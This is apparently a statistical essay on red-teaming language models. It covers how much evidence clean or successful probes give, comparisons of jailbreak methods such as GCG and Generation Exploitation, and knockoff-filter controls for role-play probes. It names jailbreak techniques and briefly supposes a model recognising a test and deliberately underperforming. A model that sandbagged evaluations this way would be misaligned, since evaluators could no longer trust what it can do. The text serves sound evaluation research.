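One success can settle an existence claim, but no number of failures can refute it. Kaur calculates how much a clean result, in which no prompt draws a harmful response, should change our view of a model. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model responds harmfully to a fraction p of prompts, and under the second to half that fraction. If n independent prompts produce no harmful response, the odds in favor of the higher rate change by a factor of

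[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

If exactly one of the n responses is harmful, the factor is

2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹,

because one harmful response is twice as likely at the higher rate, while the other n − 1 results are clean. The table gives both factors for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Higher rate p | Factor after no harmful responses | Factor after one |
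|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

If none of a model's responses to 520 prompts are harmful, that is strong evidence against a harmful-response rate of 1 percent but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01 percent. A model with a rate of 0.01 percent would produce this result 95 percent of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.1 percent would do so 59 percent of the time. A team would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that 59 percent below 5 percent. With 520 prompts and no harmful responses, the team can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate on prompts of this kind is below 0.57 percent.

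The two results are equally strong evidence when their factors multiply to 1. The second factor is about twice the first, so the first must be about 1/√2, or 0.71. For a small harm rate p, the first factor is close to e^(−np/2), which equals 0.71 when p = 0.69/n. With 520 prompts, that rate is 0.00133, or about one in 750. One harmful response is stronger evidence than a clean result only when the harm rate is lower than this.

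If p is 1 percent, the higher rate would produce about five harmful responses in 520 and the lower rate between two and three. A single harmful response therefore favors the lower rate, which is why the factor is 0.15. When p is above about 0.27 percent, one harmful response and no harmful responses both favor the lower rate, though none favors it more strongly. Kaur warns against comparing these factors with 1/ε, because they concern how often a model causes harm, while 1/ε concerns whether it can cause harm at all.

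The same reasoning applies when a capability claim fails a correction for multiple tests. With ten runs per probe, the Bonferroni correction in the running example left only a 12 percent chance of detecting a probe that passes on 20 percent of its runs. Suppose a capable model responds to one such probe and no others. An incapable model produces a false finding in less than 1 percent of campaigns, so a campaign without a finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable by about 0.88. A team that initially put the chance of this kind of capability at 50 percent should lower it to 47 percent.

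A result of "no significant evidence of the capability" therefore reflects the test as much as the model. JANUS had the same limitation because it had low power to detect small differences.

Kaur's mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and part of it goes back to a 1983 article on medical trials. Kaur assumes the harm rates because published estimates for leading models are sparse. The calculation also treats prompts as independent draws from a fixed collection, but in an adaptive campaign the choice of prompts depends on earlier results.

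### The costs of misses and false alarms

How much evidence a developer needs depends on the cost of being wrong. Kaur considers a developer who must either release a model or delay it. Releasing an unsafe model has one cost, delaying a safe one has another, and L is the first divided by the second. The developer expects to lose less by releasing the model if

(probability that it is unsafe) × L ≤ (probability that it is safe),

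which means that the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L. If the odds before testing are O, a clean result has to multiply them by 1/(L × O) or less.

Suppose an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the release is unsafe are even before testing. The clean result then has to reduce those odds to 1 to 100. With Kaur's two hypotheses, this takes 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1 percent, 9,204 for 0.1 percent and 92,097 for 0.01 percent. Running 915 prompts is practical today. For the rarest harms, a developer needs some other kind of evidence.

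The rule also applies to successes, and it separates the decision to be careful from the decision to announce a capability. Suppose the cost ratio is the same, but the odds that the model has a dangerous capability are 1 to 1,000. The developer would release the model, since these odds are below the threshold of 1 to 100. Then a probe that the team picked in advance passes a grader with a 2 percent error rate. The odds rise by a factor of 50, to 1 to 20, so the developer should delay the release and investigate. But the probability that the model has the capability is still below 5 percent, so a public statement that it does would probably be false.

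If the team had instead reported only that at least one of 200 probes passed, the odds would hardly have changed, and this evidence alone would not have justified a delay.

Even one success with a hidden token may not be enough for a public claim if the capability was very unlikely to begin with. If the odds that the model had it were 1 to 1,000, a success after 1,000 tries multiplies them by about 1,000, which only makes them even. The team can run the successful prompt once more with a new token. Because this is a single try chosen in advance, a second success can multiply the odds by up to a million. A fault in the test is then a much more plausible alternative explanation than luck.

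### A campaign as one trial

Kaur extends the argument to campaigns in which an expert chooses each prompt after reading the previous response. The expert's hundred prompts then count as one trial, and a second trial requires restarting the campaign with a different person or random seed. The relevant rates are how often the whole campaign succeeds against a capable model and how often it appears to succeed against an incapable one.

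Each success or failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable by the chance of that result if the model is capable, divided by the chance of that result if it is not. The table uses two pairs of rates that Kaur chose as illustrations.

| Chance of success, capable model | Chance of success, incapable model | Factor after a success | Factor after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
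| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 0.67 |

The two campaigns are equally likely to succeed against a capable model, but the second provides very little evidence because it "succeeds" against nearly everything. Five failures in a row with the second campaign are slightly weaker evidence than one failure with the first. If the harm rate is 0.1 percent, a team using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean responses to get as much evidence as from one failure with the first campaign.

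A team can estimate the first chance by running the campaign on a model known to be capable. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely have such models but almost never report the result. Estimating the second chance is harder and requires a model known to be incapable. If the model under test recognizes the test and deliberately does badly, the campaign would be less likely to succeed than it was against the reference model, and a failure would be weaker evidence of incapability than the table suggests.

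### Why success rates are harder to compare

A claim that a model can do something dangerous needs no success rate, because one verified success establishes it. The number of attempts and the quality of the grader matter once a team says how often a model succeeds, or that one model is more dangerous than another. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons are flawed in both respects.

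Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a comparison between the best of 392 responses and a single response. Generation Exploitation's developers reported success rates of 89 percent for their method and 31 percent for its rival, GCG, against the model Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation collects eight responses to a harmful request under each of 49 settings that control the randomness of the output, then keeps the response that a scoring model ranks highest. GCG spent 500 steps improving a string of characters to add to the request, but the developers generated only one response, using the final string. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts as well, using strings from different steps.

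To find out what the settings contributed, they collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting. About 20 percent of individual responses succeeded, except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success rose steadily as the output became more random. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small chance, which adds up over 49 attempts.

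Grading errors can create a difference between systems where there is none. In another of their examples, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the grader is right 80 percent of the time for both. For the first system, the grader recognizes 76 percent of real successes and wrongly counts 16 percent of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46 percent. For the second, it recognizes 90 percent of successes and miscounts 30 percent of failures, so the measured rate is 60 percent. Using the same grader for both systems doesn't make the comparison fair, even if its overall accuracy is the same for each.

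Small technical choices have effects of a similar size. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one Llama model with several reasonable software setups and got success rates from 71 to 85 percent. When they left out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, the rate was 47 percent.

Even a carefully reported count can leave the rate unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the number of bad responses, so readers can't work out how often a user would encounter one.

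One of these criticisms also applies to existence claims. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test set. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy for only one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly acceptable for two. A success on one of the acceptable prompts may be genuine and still show nothing dangerous. Before the campaign starts, the team therefore has to define which successes would matter.

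### Existence, reliability and cost

Whether a model can do something, how reliably it does so and what resources each success takes are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. One success in thousands of tries may matter little in practice, but that would not show that the model lacks the capability.

Evaluators increasingly report whether a model can complete a task separately from how reliably it does so. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed an earlier and easier test network of the AI Security Institute in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The first three successes had already shown that the model could do it, so the later result added information about reliability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports both the number of challenges the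 model solved at least once, 20 out of 22, and an average success rate of 59 percent on longer attack scenarios. The AI Security Institute also estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 80 or 50 percent, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

If each run succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for compromising the institute's hardest network was $168. An attack with the same cost per run that worked only once in 1,000 runs would cost $168,000 per success, which would deter most criminals but not a government. Costs can also fall quickly, as the median for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was $429.

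A single success is more worrying when the prompt was hard to find but works reliably than when the prompt itself rarely works. If a team tries 1,000 prompts and finds one that succeeds nearly every time, anyone who learns that prompt can skip the search. If the best prompt works once in 1,000 runs, an attacker needs about 1,000 more runs for each further success. A team can tell these cases apart by rerunning its successful prompt, and should report that prompt's success rate alongside the number of prompts it tried.

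Low reliability offers more protection when an attacker can't recognize a success. Someone breaking into a network knows when an attempt has worked and can keep trying until one does. Someone with 1,000 sets of laboratory instructions, only one of them correct, would have to test them or already have the expertise to pick out the right one. Failed attempts can also expose an attacker. The institute's network had no security team monitoring it, so we can't tell from the results how many attempts a model would get against a network that did.

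## Whether a control prompt can be exchangeable with a red-team prompt

A verified success needs no control, but most campaigns end with many passes that nobody has fully verified. To use the knockoff filter on these passes, the team needs controls that satisfy pairwise exchangeability, which is hard to achieve when the team has to write or choose the controls itself.

### Three kinds of control

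The most obvious control is the probe rewritten without the suspected trigger. If a team thinks a role-play story gets a model to explain how to break into a network, the control is a request for the same explanation without the story. The null hypothesis is that the story doesn't affect the score. This can be true even when the model has the capability. If the model explains the attack with or without the story, the probe and the control both pass, the difference in their scores is zero, and the filter reports nothing.

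A probe and its control are not exchangeable if the rewriting changes something else that affects the score. For example, the role-play probe may be 400 words long and its control 40. A longer prompt may draw a longer answer, and a grader may pass long failed answers more often than short ones. The probe will then tend to score higher than its control even if the story doesn't help the model with the task.

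The team can avoid differences in wording by running the same prompt on a reference model that lacks the capability. The null hypothesis is that the tested model scores no better than the reference model. The two scores are not exchangeable if the models fail in different ways. For example, a weak reference model may refuse in one line, while the tested model writes a fluent but wrong answer that the grader is more likely to pass. An older version of the tested model is likely to be a closer match, but it may already have part of the capability, which would hide a real effect.

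Shuffling takes the least work because it needs no new runs. A team grades each response against another probe's task, and the null hypothesis is that a response fits its own task no better than another probe's. But a wrong answer about password theft still uses the vocabulary of password theft, so a lenient grader is more likely to pass it for that task than for one about cell culture. This control can therefore expose a grader that passes almost any response, but not one that passes any response relevant to the task.

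The team can also shuffle the labels that mark each run as coming from the probe or the control. JANUS's decoys apply the same idea to properties of questions instead of prompts. The null hypothesis is that all the runs are exchangeable. As in an ordinary permutation test, a prompt that fools the grader every time makes that hypothesis false even if the model can't do the task.

### How random assignment makes a pair fair

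A team can guarantee exchangeability by choosing at random which prompt gets the trigger. Suppose it writes two tasks about network intrusion and tosses a coin to choose which one to wrap in the role-play story. The wrapped task is the probe and the plain one is the control. If the story has no effect on either score, the first task might score 0.3 and the second 0.1 regardless of the toss. The probe's score minus the control's is then equally likely to be 0.2 or −0.2.

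The two tasks can differ in difficulty. This widens the margin and makes real effects harder to detect, but the sign of a null pair still depends only on the coin. If the team tosses a separate coin for each pair, and the assignment in one pair doesn't affect the scores in another, the signs of the null pairs are independent fair coin flips, as the proof of the knockoff filter requires.

The team has to randomize the thing it wants to test. If it writes a probe and a differently worded control and randomizes only the order in which it runs them, drift in the grader won't systematically favor either prompt, but the difference in wording can still affect the result. Randomizing can't make two different models alike either. The team can flip a coin to decide which model gets which of two tasks, but if the grader favors one model's style, that model will still tend to win.

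If the story only makes an incapable model's refusals look like compliance, it still raises the score, so random assignment doesn't help. The team can reduce the problem by giving the control a placebo, a story of similar length and strangeness that lacks the part the team suspects is effective. The team then flips a coin to decide which task gets the real story and which gets the placebo.

### The cost of an unfair coin

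Many controls will not be perfectly fair, so a team needs to know how much a small bias matters. Suppose that each null probe beats its control with probability at most ρ, whatever the margin and whatever happens in the other pairs. Then

FDR ≤ q × ρ / (1 − ρ).

The proof starts from the same place as the one for fair coins. If V⁺ is the number of null probes that win by at least the threshold and V⁻ is the number of null pairs in which the control does, the FDR is at most q times the expected value of V⁺ / (1 + V⁻). For a threshold fixed in advance and n null pairs with a win probability of exactly ρ, that expected value is the sum, for k from 1 to n, of

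k / (n − k + 1) × C(n, k) × ρᵏ(1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The first two factors again multiply to C(n, k − 1). Taking ρ / (1 − ρ) out of the sum leaves the probabilities of getting 0, 1, …, n − 1 heads in n tosses, which add up to 1 − ρⁿ. The expected value is therefore

ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 − ρⁿ),

which is less than ρ / (1 − ρ).

To handle a threshold that depends on the data, Barber and colleagues consider one null pair at a time. For each pair, they use the threshold that the selection rule would give if the probe had won. This threshold doesn't depend on which prompt won the pair, and it equals the real threshold if the probe did win. The pair therefore adds to V⁺ / (1 + V⁻) only if its probe wins by at least this threshold. It then adds 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of other null pairs in which the control wins by at least the same threshold.

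Given everything except the winner of this pair, a probe win is at most ρ / (1 − ρ) times as likely as a control win, so we can count control wins instead of probe wins and multiply by ρ / (1 − ρ). If L null pairs have control wins beyond their thresholds, those thresholds are all the same, because turning any one of these control wins into a probe win changes the counts in the same way. Each of these pairs contributes 1/L, so the total is 1, or 0 if L is zero. The expected value of V⁺ / (1 + V⁻) is therefore at most ρ / (1 − ρ).

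A team that knows a limit on ρ can compensate by choosing a smaller q, but it then needs a longer list of findings:

| Highest chance ρ that a null probe wins | FDR bound at q = 0.1 | q needed for a 10% bound | Fewest probes the team can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 0.100 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 12% | 0.082 | 13 |
| 0.60 | 15% | 0.067 | 15 |
| 0.70 | 23% | 0.043 | 24 |
| 0.80 | 40% | 0.025 | 40 |

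The actual FDR can be much lower than the bound. If no probe works and ρ is 0.6, the ten largest differences all favor the probe only 0.6 percent of the time, so a team with q = 0.1 will rarely report anything. The FDR comes close to the bound when many probes work, because the threshold is then low enough to include many null probes.

### Controls of uneven quality

Some controls in a campaign will be better than others. Barber and colleagues prove a more general theorem that covers this case. For each null pair, let E be the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the scores as they fell divided by the probability of the same scores swapped. E is zero for a perfect control. For any ε of zero or more,

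FDR ≤ q × e^ε + (probability that some null pair has E above ε).

If no null pair exceeds ε, this is the unfair-coin bound with e^ε = ρ / (1 − ρ), so a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an ε of about 0.41. At q = 0.1, that bound is 15 percent. If 5 percent of campaigns contain a null pair that exceeds this ε, the bound rises to 15 + 5 = 20 percent.

The theorem also limits the damage from a few bad controls. The expected share of the list made up of false findings with E at or below ε is at most q × e^ε, however bad the other controls are. The bad controls can still add false findings of their own, which this limit doesn't cover.

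Barber and colleagues also show that, in regression, the bound is close to the best possible for small errors. If the controls are detectably wrong by ε in nearly every dataset, there is a selection method whose FDR is at least about q × (1 + ε). With correct controls, the same method would have an FDR of exactly q. For small ε, q × (1 + ε) is almost the same as q × e^ε. The method in their proof is not the knockoff filter, so the filter may have a lower FDR.

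For a red team, the most useful part of this work may be that only the scores have to be exchangeable. A reader can tell a role-play probe from its plain control, but this does no harm if, for a null probe, the scores don't show which is which. Barber and colleagues expect the FDR to be lower in practice than their bound because researchers don't usually choose a score for its ability to tell originals from knockoffs.

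### When the probe is the best of five drafts

A red team can create such a score by accident if it selects its probes with the same score it later tests. Suppose it writes five drafts of each probe, runs them all, and keeps the one with the highest score, but writes only one draft of the control. If the model lacks the capability and the six drafts are exchangeable, each is equally likely to score highest, ties aside. The control scores higher than the selected probe only if it scores higher than all five drafts, so the null probe wins 5 times in 6. This makes ρ / (1 − ρ) equal to 5 and raises a bound of 10 percent to 50 percent.

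The bound is looser than that, because ρ has to hold at every margin and the probe's advantage is greater at large margins. The probe leads by a lot if any one of its five drafts is very lucky, but the control does so only if it is very lucky and all five drafts do badly. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, in which high scores become steadily rarer, the odds that the probe wins rise from 1 to 1 at the smallest margins to almost 15 to 1 at the largest.

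For pass-or-fail grades, suppose again that the grader wrongly passes 2 percent of failed responses, with independent errors, and that the team runs each draft ten times. Among 200 null pairs, the probe will lead by at least 0.2 in about 13 pairs, and the control will lead by that much in about one. If the model lacks the capability, a team using q = 0.1 will report false findings in roughly 30 percent of campaigns.

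The team can remove this luck by choosing the draft using one set of runs, then scoring both it and the control on fresh runs. If the five drafts were equally likely to fool the grader, the probe again has an even chance of outscoring the control. Retesting doesn't help if one draft reliably fools the grader.

In a fairer design, the team also writes five drafts of the control and keeps the best by the same score, so both prompts are the best of five. If the drafts are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, the pair is fair even without fresh runs. A prompt that a team has refined through 50 rounds on the tested model may also exploit quirks of that model. For a fair comparison with a reference model, the team would have to search separately on that model with the same effort, rather than run only the final prompt on it.

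### Evidence from texts and their rewrites

No published study seems to have measured whether red-team controls are exchangeable with probes. The closest evidence comes from two studies that paired texts with rewritten versions. *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (Liu, 2026) tries to find the human-written texts in a collection that also contains AI-written ones. The null hypothesis for each text is that an AI wrote it, and the control is a language model's rewrite of that text. Rewriting should move a human text closer to a language model's style, which an AI text already has.

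Liu proves that an AI text and its rewrite are exchangeable if

P(T) × K(R | T) = P(R) × K(T | R),

where P(T) is the probability that the AI writes text T and K(R | T) is the probability that the rewriter turns T into R. In other words, writing T and then rewriting it as R must be as likely as writing R and then rewriting it as T. Suppose the AI can write only a plain version of a sentence, with probability 0.6, or an ornate one, with probability 0.4. If the rewriter makes the plain version ornate 20 percent of the time, it has to make the ornate version plain 30 percent of the time, since 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3.

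A rewriter that only simplifies would break this condition, and so would a red team's rewriter that always removes a trigger and never adds one. The second rewriter's controls could still be fair, but only if the trigger had no effect on the scores of null probes.

Liu tested the method on texts from four AI models in 19 subject areas, with a fifth model as the rewriter, so there was little reason to expect the condition to hold exactly. The table gives the results for texts from GPT-3.5 Turbo with three scores. The likelihood score measures the probability a language model assigns to each text, and L2D and ImBD use models trained to tell human from AI writing. In a fair comparison, half of the null differences would be positive.

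| Score | Null differences that are positive | FDR at a 20% target | Human texts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2D | 31% | 17% | 83% |
| ImBD | 47% | 22% | 68% |
| Likelihood | 50% | 20% | 22% |

Liu corrected the FDR figures for bias by taking known AI texts from another subject area, calculating their average difference, and subtracting it from every difference in the area under test. After correction, the FDR for L2D was about 16 percent with the texts of two other models, and Liu gives an overall range of 16 to 28 percent for L2D and ImBD. The method therefore came fairly close to its target with imperfect controls but did not always stay below it.

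The share of positive differences was a poor guide to the FDR. With ImBD, slightly less than half of the null texts had positive differences, yet the FDR was slightly above the target. This may be because the filter selects texts with large differences, and a score can be fair overall but biased among those texts. Likelihood, the fairest score by share of positive differences, also detected the fewest human texts.

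A red team could make a similar correction if it knew that some pairs were null, for instance because they came from a model without the capability. But subtracting an average only shifts every difference by the same amount. If large differences mostly favor the probe and small ones mostly favor the control, the differences will still be lopsided after the shift.

Liu also found that the choice of scoring model can spoil a control. When the model that wrote the rewrites also calculated the likelihood scores, the null differences were very skewed, so Liu used a smaller model for the scores. A red team could have the same problem if its grader and its reference model are closely related, because the grader may grade the reference model's responses differently from those of the tested model.

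### Paraphrases in a search for training data

*A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses paraphrases as controls to detect which texts a language model was trained on. The null hypothesis is that a text was not in the training data. A model trained on a text should fit it better than it fits a paraphrase. The score measures how little the model's parameters would have to change in response to the text, and the control score is the average for ten paraphrases.

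The researchers trained three small models on part of each of three collections of text, so they knew which findings were false. The target false discovery rate was 10 percent.

| Collection | FDR, GPT-2 | FDR, Pythia | FDR, GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | 19.7% | 23.0% | 19.3% |
| XSum (summaries of BBC articles) | 23.8% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| BBC Real Time (BBC articles) | 10.1% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

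The FDR exceeded the target in seven of the nine cases, though by no more than one percentage point in three of them. With one paraphrase per text instead of ten, the FDR ranged from 8.3 to 20.7 percent and again exceeded the target seven times. If the highest figure in the table reflects the true FDR, the unfair-coin bound implies that some null texts had at least a 70 percent chance of beating their paraphrases.

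Hu and colleagues attribute the excess to imperfect paraphrases. When they kept only a subset of the non-training texts, chosen to make the null differences more symmetric, the FDR stayed closer to its target. The result supports their explanation, but selecting texts this way isn't a practical remedy because, as they acknowledge, a real user wouldn't know which texts were outside the training data.

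### Why averaging several controls can break the method

Using ten paraphrases causes a separate problem, which would remain even if every paraphrase were a perfect control. In their proof, Hu and colleagues subtract each paraphrase's score from the original's and treat the signs of the ten differences as independent coin flips. But all ten differences contain the same original score, so if the original happens to score high, they will probably all be positive.

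Using the average of the controls is safe if scores are distributed symmetrically around their mean, but not if they are skewed. Suppose null scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the team averages so many controls that the average is almost exactly 1. A null original beats that average with probability e⁻¹, or 37 percent. It can never lose by more than 1, because no score can be below zero, but it wins by more than 1 with probability e⁻², or 14 percent.

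All the largest null differences are therefore positive. Among 200 null originals, about 27 win by more than 1 and none lose by that much. The ratio in the selection rule is about 1/27, well below 0.1, so the method reports about 27 findings, all false. With the study's ten controls, a null original wins 39 percent of the time but is about 74 times as likely to win by 2 or more as to lose by that much.

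Pass-or-fail grades are even more skewed. Suppose a red team gives each of 200 null probes ten controls, runs every prompt ten times, and uses a grader that wrongly passes 2 percent of failures. The average pass rate of each probe's controls will be close to 2 percent and will seldom exceed 6 percent. About 37 of the probes will pass at least once by luck, which gives them a pass rate of 10 percent or more. With q = 0.1, the team will report about 30 false findings in nearly every campaign.

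Several controls can still be useful if each one competes with the probe for the highest score. *Controlling the FDR in variable selection via multiple knockoffs* (Emery and Keich, 2019) requires that, for a null variable, any reordering of its score and its knockoffs' scores leaves the joint distribution unchanged. In a simple version for red-teaming, the team compares a probe with d controls and records which of the d + 1 prompts scores highest and its margin over the second-highest score. If the reordering condition holds, a null probe scores highest with probability at most 1/(d + 1).

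In the unfair-coin bound, ρ / (1 − ρ) is then 1/d, so the team can let the ratio in the selection rule go as high as d × q and still have an FDR of at most q. With ten controls per probe and q = 0.1, the limit is 1, so the team needs only one finding instead of at least ten. However, 200 probes would take 22,000 responses instead of 4,000.

The probe and its ten controls must all be exchangeable with one another, which is a stronger condition than each control being exchangeable with the probe on its own. Emery and Keich note that the randomized knockoffs in Barber and Candès's published code don't meet it. Ten rewrites of one probe may not meet it either, because each was made from the probe and may resemble it more than it resembles the other rewrites. A team could meet the condition by writing eleven tasks and choosing one at random to receive the trigger. If the grader might react to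 the trigger itself, the team would give the other ten a placebo.

### Testing whether the controls are fair

A common way to check knockoffs is to test whether a classifier can tell them from the originals. Blain, Thirion and colleagues (2024), in *When Knockoffs fail*, train a classifier on some of the originals and knockoffs and test it on the rest. If the two have the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than guess, so an accuracy well above 50 percent shows that exchangeability fails.

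Blain and colleagues tried this on brain scans with simulated outcomes. With knockoffs from a standard method, which assumes normally distributed data, the classifier was right 95 percent of the time and the share of false discoveries was too high. Their own method predicts each variable from all the others. With its knockoffs, the classifier was right 51 percent of the time and the share of false discoveries was under control.

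A classifier accuracy near 50 percent doesn't prove that the controls are fair, because the classifier may be too weak or have too little data to find a difference. In one of the simulations, its accuracy against most kinds of knockoff rose as the sample grew, probably because it had more examples to learn from.

The classifier also does not use the pairing between originals and knockoffs. Blain and colleagues took valid knockoffs and shuffled half of the pairings. The classifier received the same two sets of data as before, so its accuracy could not change, but the method no longer controlled the FDR. They therefore add a second check, in which an algorithm finds the closest overall matching between originals and knockoffs. If that matching differs from the actual pairing, exchangeability fails. Even knockoffs that pass both checks may not be exchangeable.

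A classifier given the prompts will easily detect the trigger, which is harmless if the scores of null pairs are still exchangeable. A classifier given the scores from the campaign itself can't distinguish an unfair control from a real capability, so the red team needs pairs that it knows to be null. It can get them by running all its probes and controls on a model without the capability. It can then check whether the probes score higher than their controls about half the time, especially in pairs where the scores differ by a large margin.

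This trial run has little power among the pairs with the largest differences, where it matters most. With 20 such pairs, the team needs at least 15 probe wins to reject a fair coin at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test. The chance of seeing that many is only 13 percent if null probes really win 60 percent of the time, and 42 percent if they win 70 percent of the time. The trial also relies on the grader treating the incapable model's failures like those of the tested model.

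The team can instead use the trial to estimate how large ρ might be. If the probes win exactly 10 of the 20 pairs, and the pairs are independent, the 95 percent upper limit on ρ is still about 0.7. To keep the FDR bound at 10 percent, the team would have to set q to 0.043 and could report only lists of 24 or more probes.

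## Whether the prompts of one campaign count as separate evidence

The knockoff filter can produce false findings even when every probe has a perfect control. Its proof treats the signs of the null pairs as independent coin flips, so the result of one pair must not help predict the result of another. Barber and colleagues require that, for each null pair, a win be no more likely than a loss, given the size of that pair's difference and all the other differences in the campaign. *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* gives the biologists' version, that a false match must be at least as likely to be a decoy as a real sequence, "independently of everything else".

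### Why red-team results tend to agree

Many red-team prompts are variations on a template, such as a role-play story with a gap for the task. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) describes 793 attack runs against AI systems that use a web browser. The runs come from 56 templates in eight families, or about 14 runs per template. If a grader misjudges the responses to one template, it may make the same error in all of that template's runs.

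Results from prompts with different templates can also share a cause. One author tends to reuse the same phrases and tactics, and one grader's flaws affect the grading of every response. Later prompts often copy earlier successful ones.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this kind of copying in a language model that learned to write attacks. The model received a reward only when an attack on a smaller model succeeded. For each harmful request, Tava calculated how much the attacks differed in meaning. In two of the three training runs, this variety rose at first. By the end of all three, it had fallen to 61 to 63 percent of its starting level, while the success rate had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

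Tava set the criterion for a loss of variety in advance but decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported confidence intervals suggest. If the grader reacts to wording, similar wording makes the signs of two pairs likely to agree, though it doesn't prove that they will. A person who follows up successes has the same incentive to repeat what worked.

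### Twenty templates with ten probes each

Suppose a team has 200 null probes, ten from each of 20 templates. For each template, the team writes two versions of a story and tosses one coin to decide which version goes into all ten probes and which goes into all ten controls. If the grader favors one version, either all ten probes win or all ten controls do. Before the toss, each probe has an even chance of beating its control, but the ten signs in a template are always the same.

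Suppose also that the ten largest differences come from a single template, perhaps the one that confuses the grader most. Half the time, all the probes in that template win. The filter then counts ten wins and no losses at the smallest of those ten differences. The ratio is (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1, which satisfies the rule for q = 0.1. At least half of such campaigns therefore report a capability the model lacks. With 200 independent signs, the ten largest differences would all favor the probe in only one campaign in 1,024.

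The bound for unfair coins doesn't help here. Once nine probes in a template are known to have won, the tenth is certain to win too. The highest chance of a win is therefore 1, which makes the bound infinite.

Weaker agreement also makes it more likely that the ten largest differences all favor the probe. This happens in 17 percent of campaigns if each pair follows its template's coin 90 percent of the time and goes the other way otherwise, and in 2.8 percent if each pair follows the coin 75 percent of the time. The second figure is below the 10 percent target but about 29 times as high as with independent signs.

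### Counting each template once

The team can restore the independent coin flips by giving each template a single score, such as the sum of the ten differences or the best probe's score minus the best control's. If none of the ten probes works, a template's score is equally likely to be positive or negative by the same amount, because swapping the two versions of the story only reverses its sign. This gives the team 20 coin flips, one for each template.

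*The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (2016) does the same for groups of related variables. Its error rate is the expected share of reported groups that have no effect.

With q = 0.1, the filter still needs at least ten findings, which is now half of the 20 templates. If only a few templates work, the team can use the sign test on the five templates with the largest differences to test whether any of them works. Both results apply to templates and do not identify the particular probes that worked.

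Biologists found the same problem when searching for peptides. A machine may measure one peptide many times, so one mistaken identification can appear in many similar spectra. In *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy*, He, Fu and colleagues (2015) prove that the decoy method controls the false discovery rate (FDR) if researchers keep only the best match for each peptide and add 1 to the decoy count. Their proof assumes that each false match is equally likely to be a real sequence or a decoy, independently of the others. They found it difficult to control the FDR for individual spectra, and *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* still calls using decoys for this purpose "inherently problematic".

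### The design effect

Correlation also affects methods that count passes without using controls. Suppose that prompts come in groups of m, and that ρ is now the correlation between the scores of two prompts in the same group. If each score has variance σ², the sum of m scores has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ².

Without correlation, the variance would be mσ². Dividing the first by the second gives the design effect,

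1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The paper defines ρ as the share of total variance that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise average.

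With ten prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 200 prompts then give about as much information as 105 independent ones, and a confidence interval for the success rate should be 38 percent wider than if all 200 were independent, since √1.9 ≈ 1.38.

The table applies this to the earlier test in which a grader wrongly passes 2 percent of failed responses and a team treats eight passes out of 200 as significant. The last column uses a beta-binomial model, which lets the false-pass rate vary between templates. Kaur recommends this model for grouped prompts.

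| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Chance of eight or more false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 21% |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 33% |

In the last row, all ten responses to a template pass or fail together. A single template can therefore produce ten false passes, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent.

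Finding no harmful responses is also less informative when the prompts are related. If a model responds harmfully to 1 percent of prompts, 200 independent prompts will all draw harmless responses 13 percent of the time. If the prompts come from templates that each succeed or fail as a whole, this happens 82 percent of the time.

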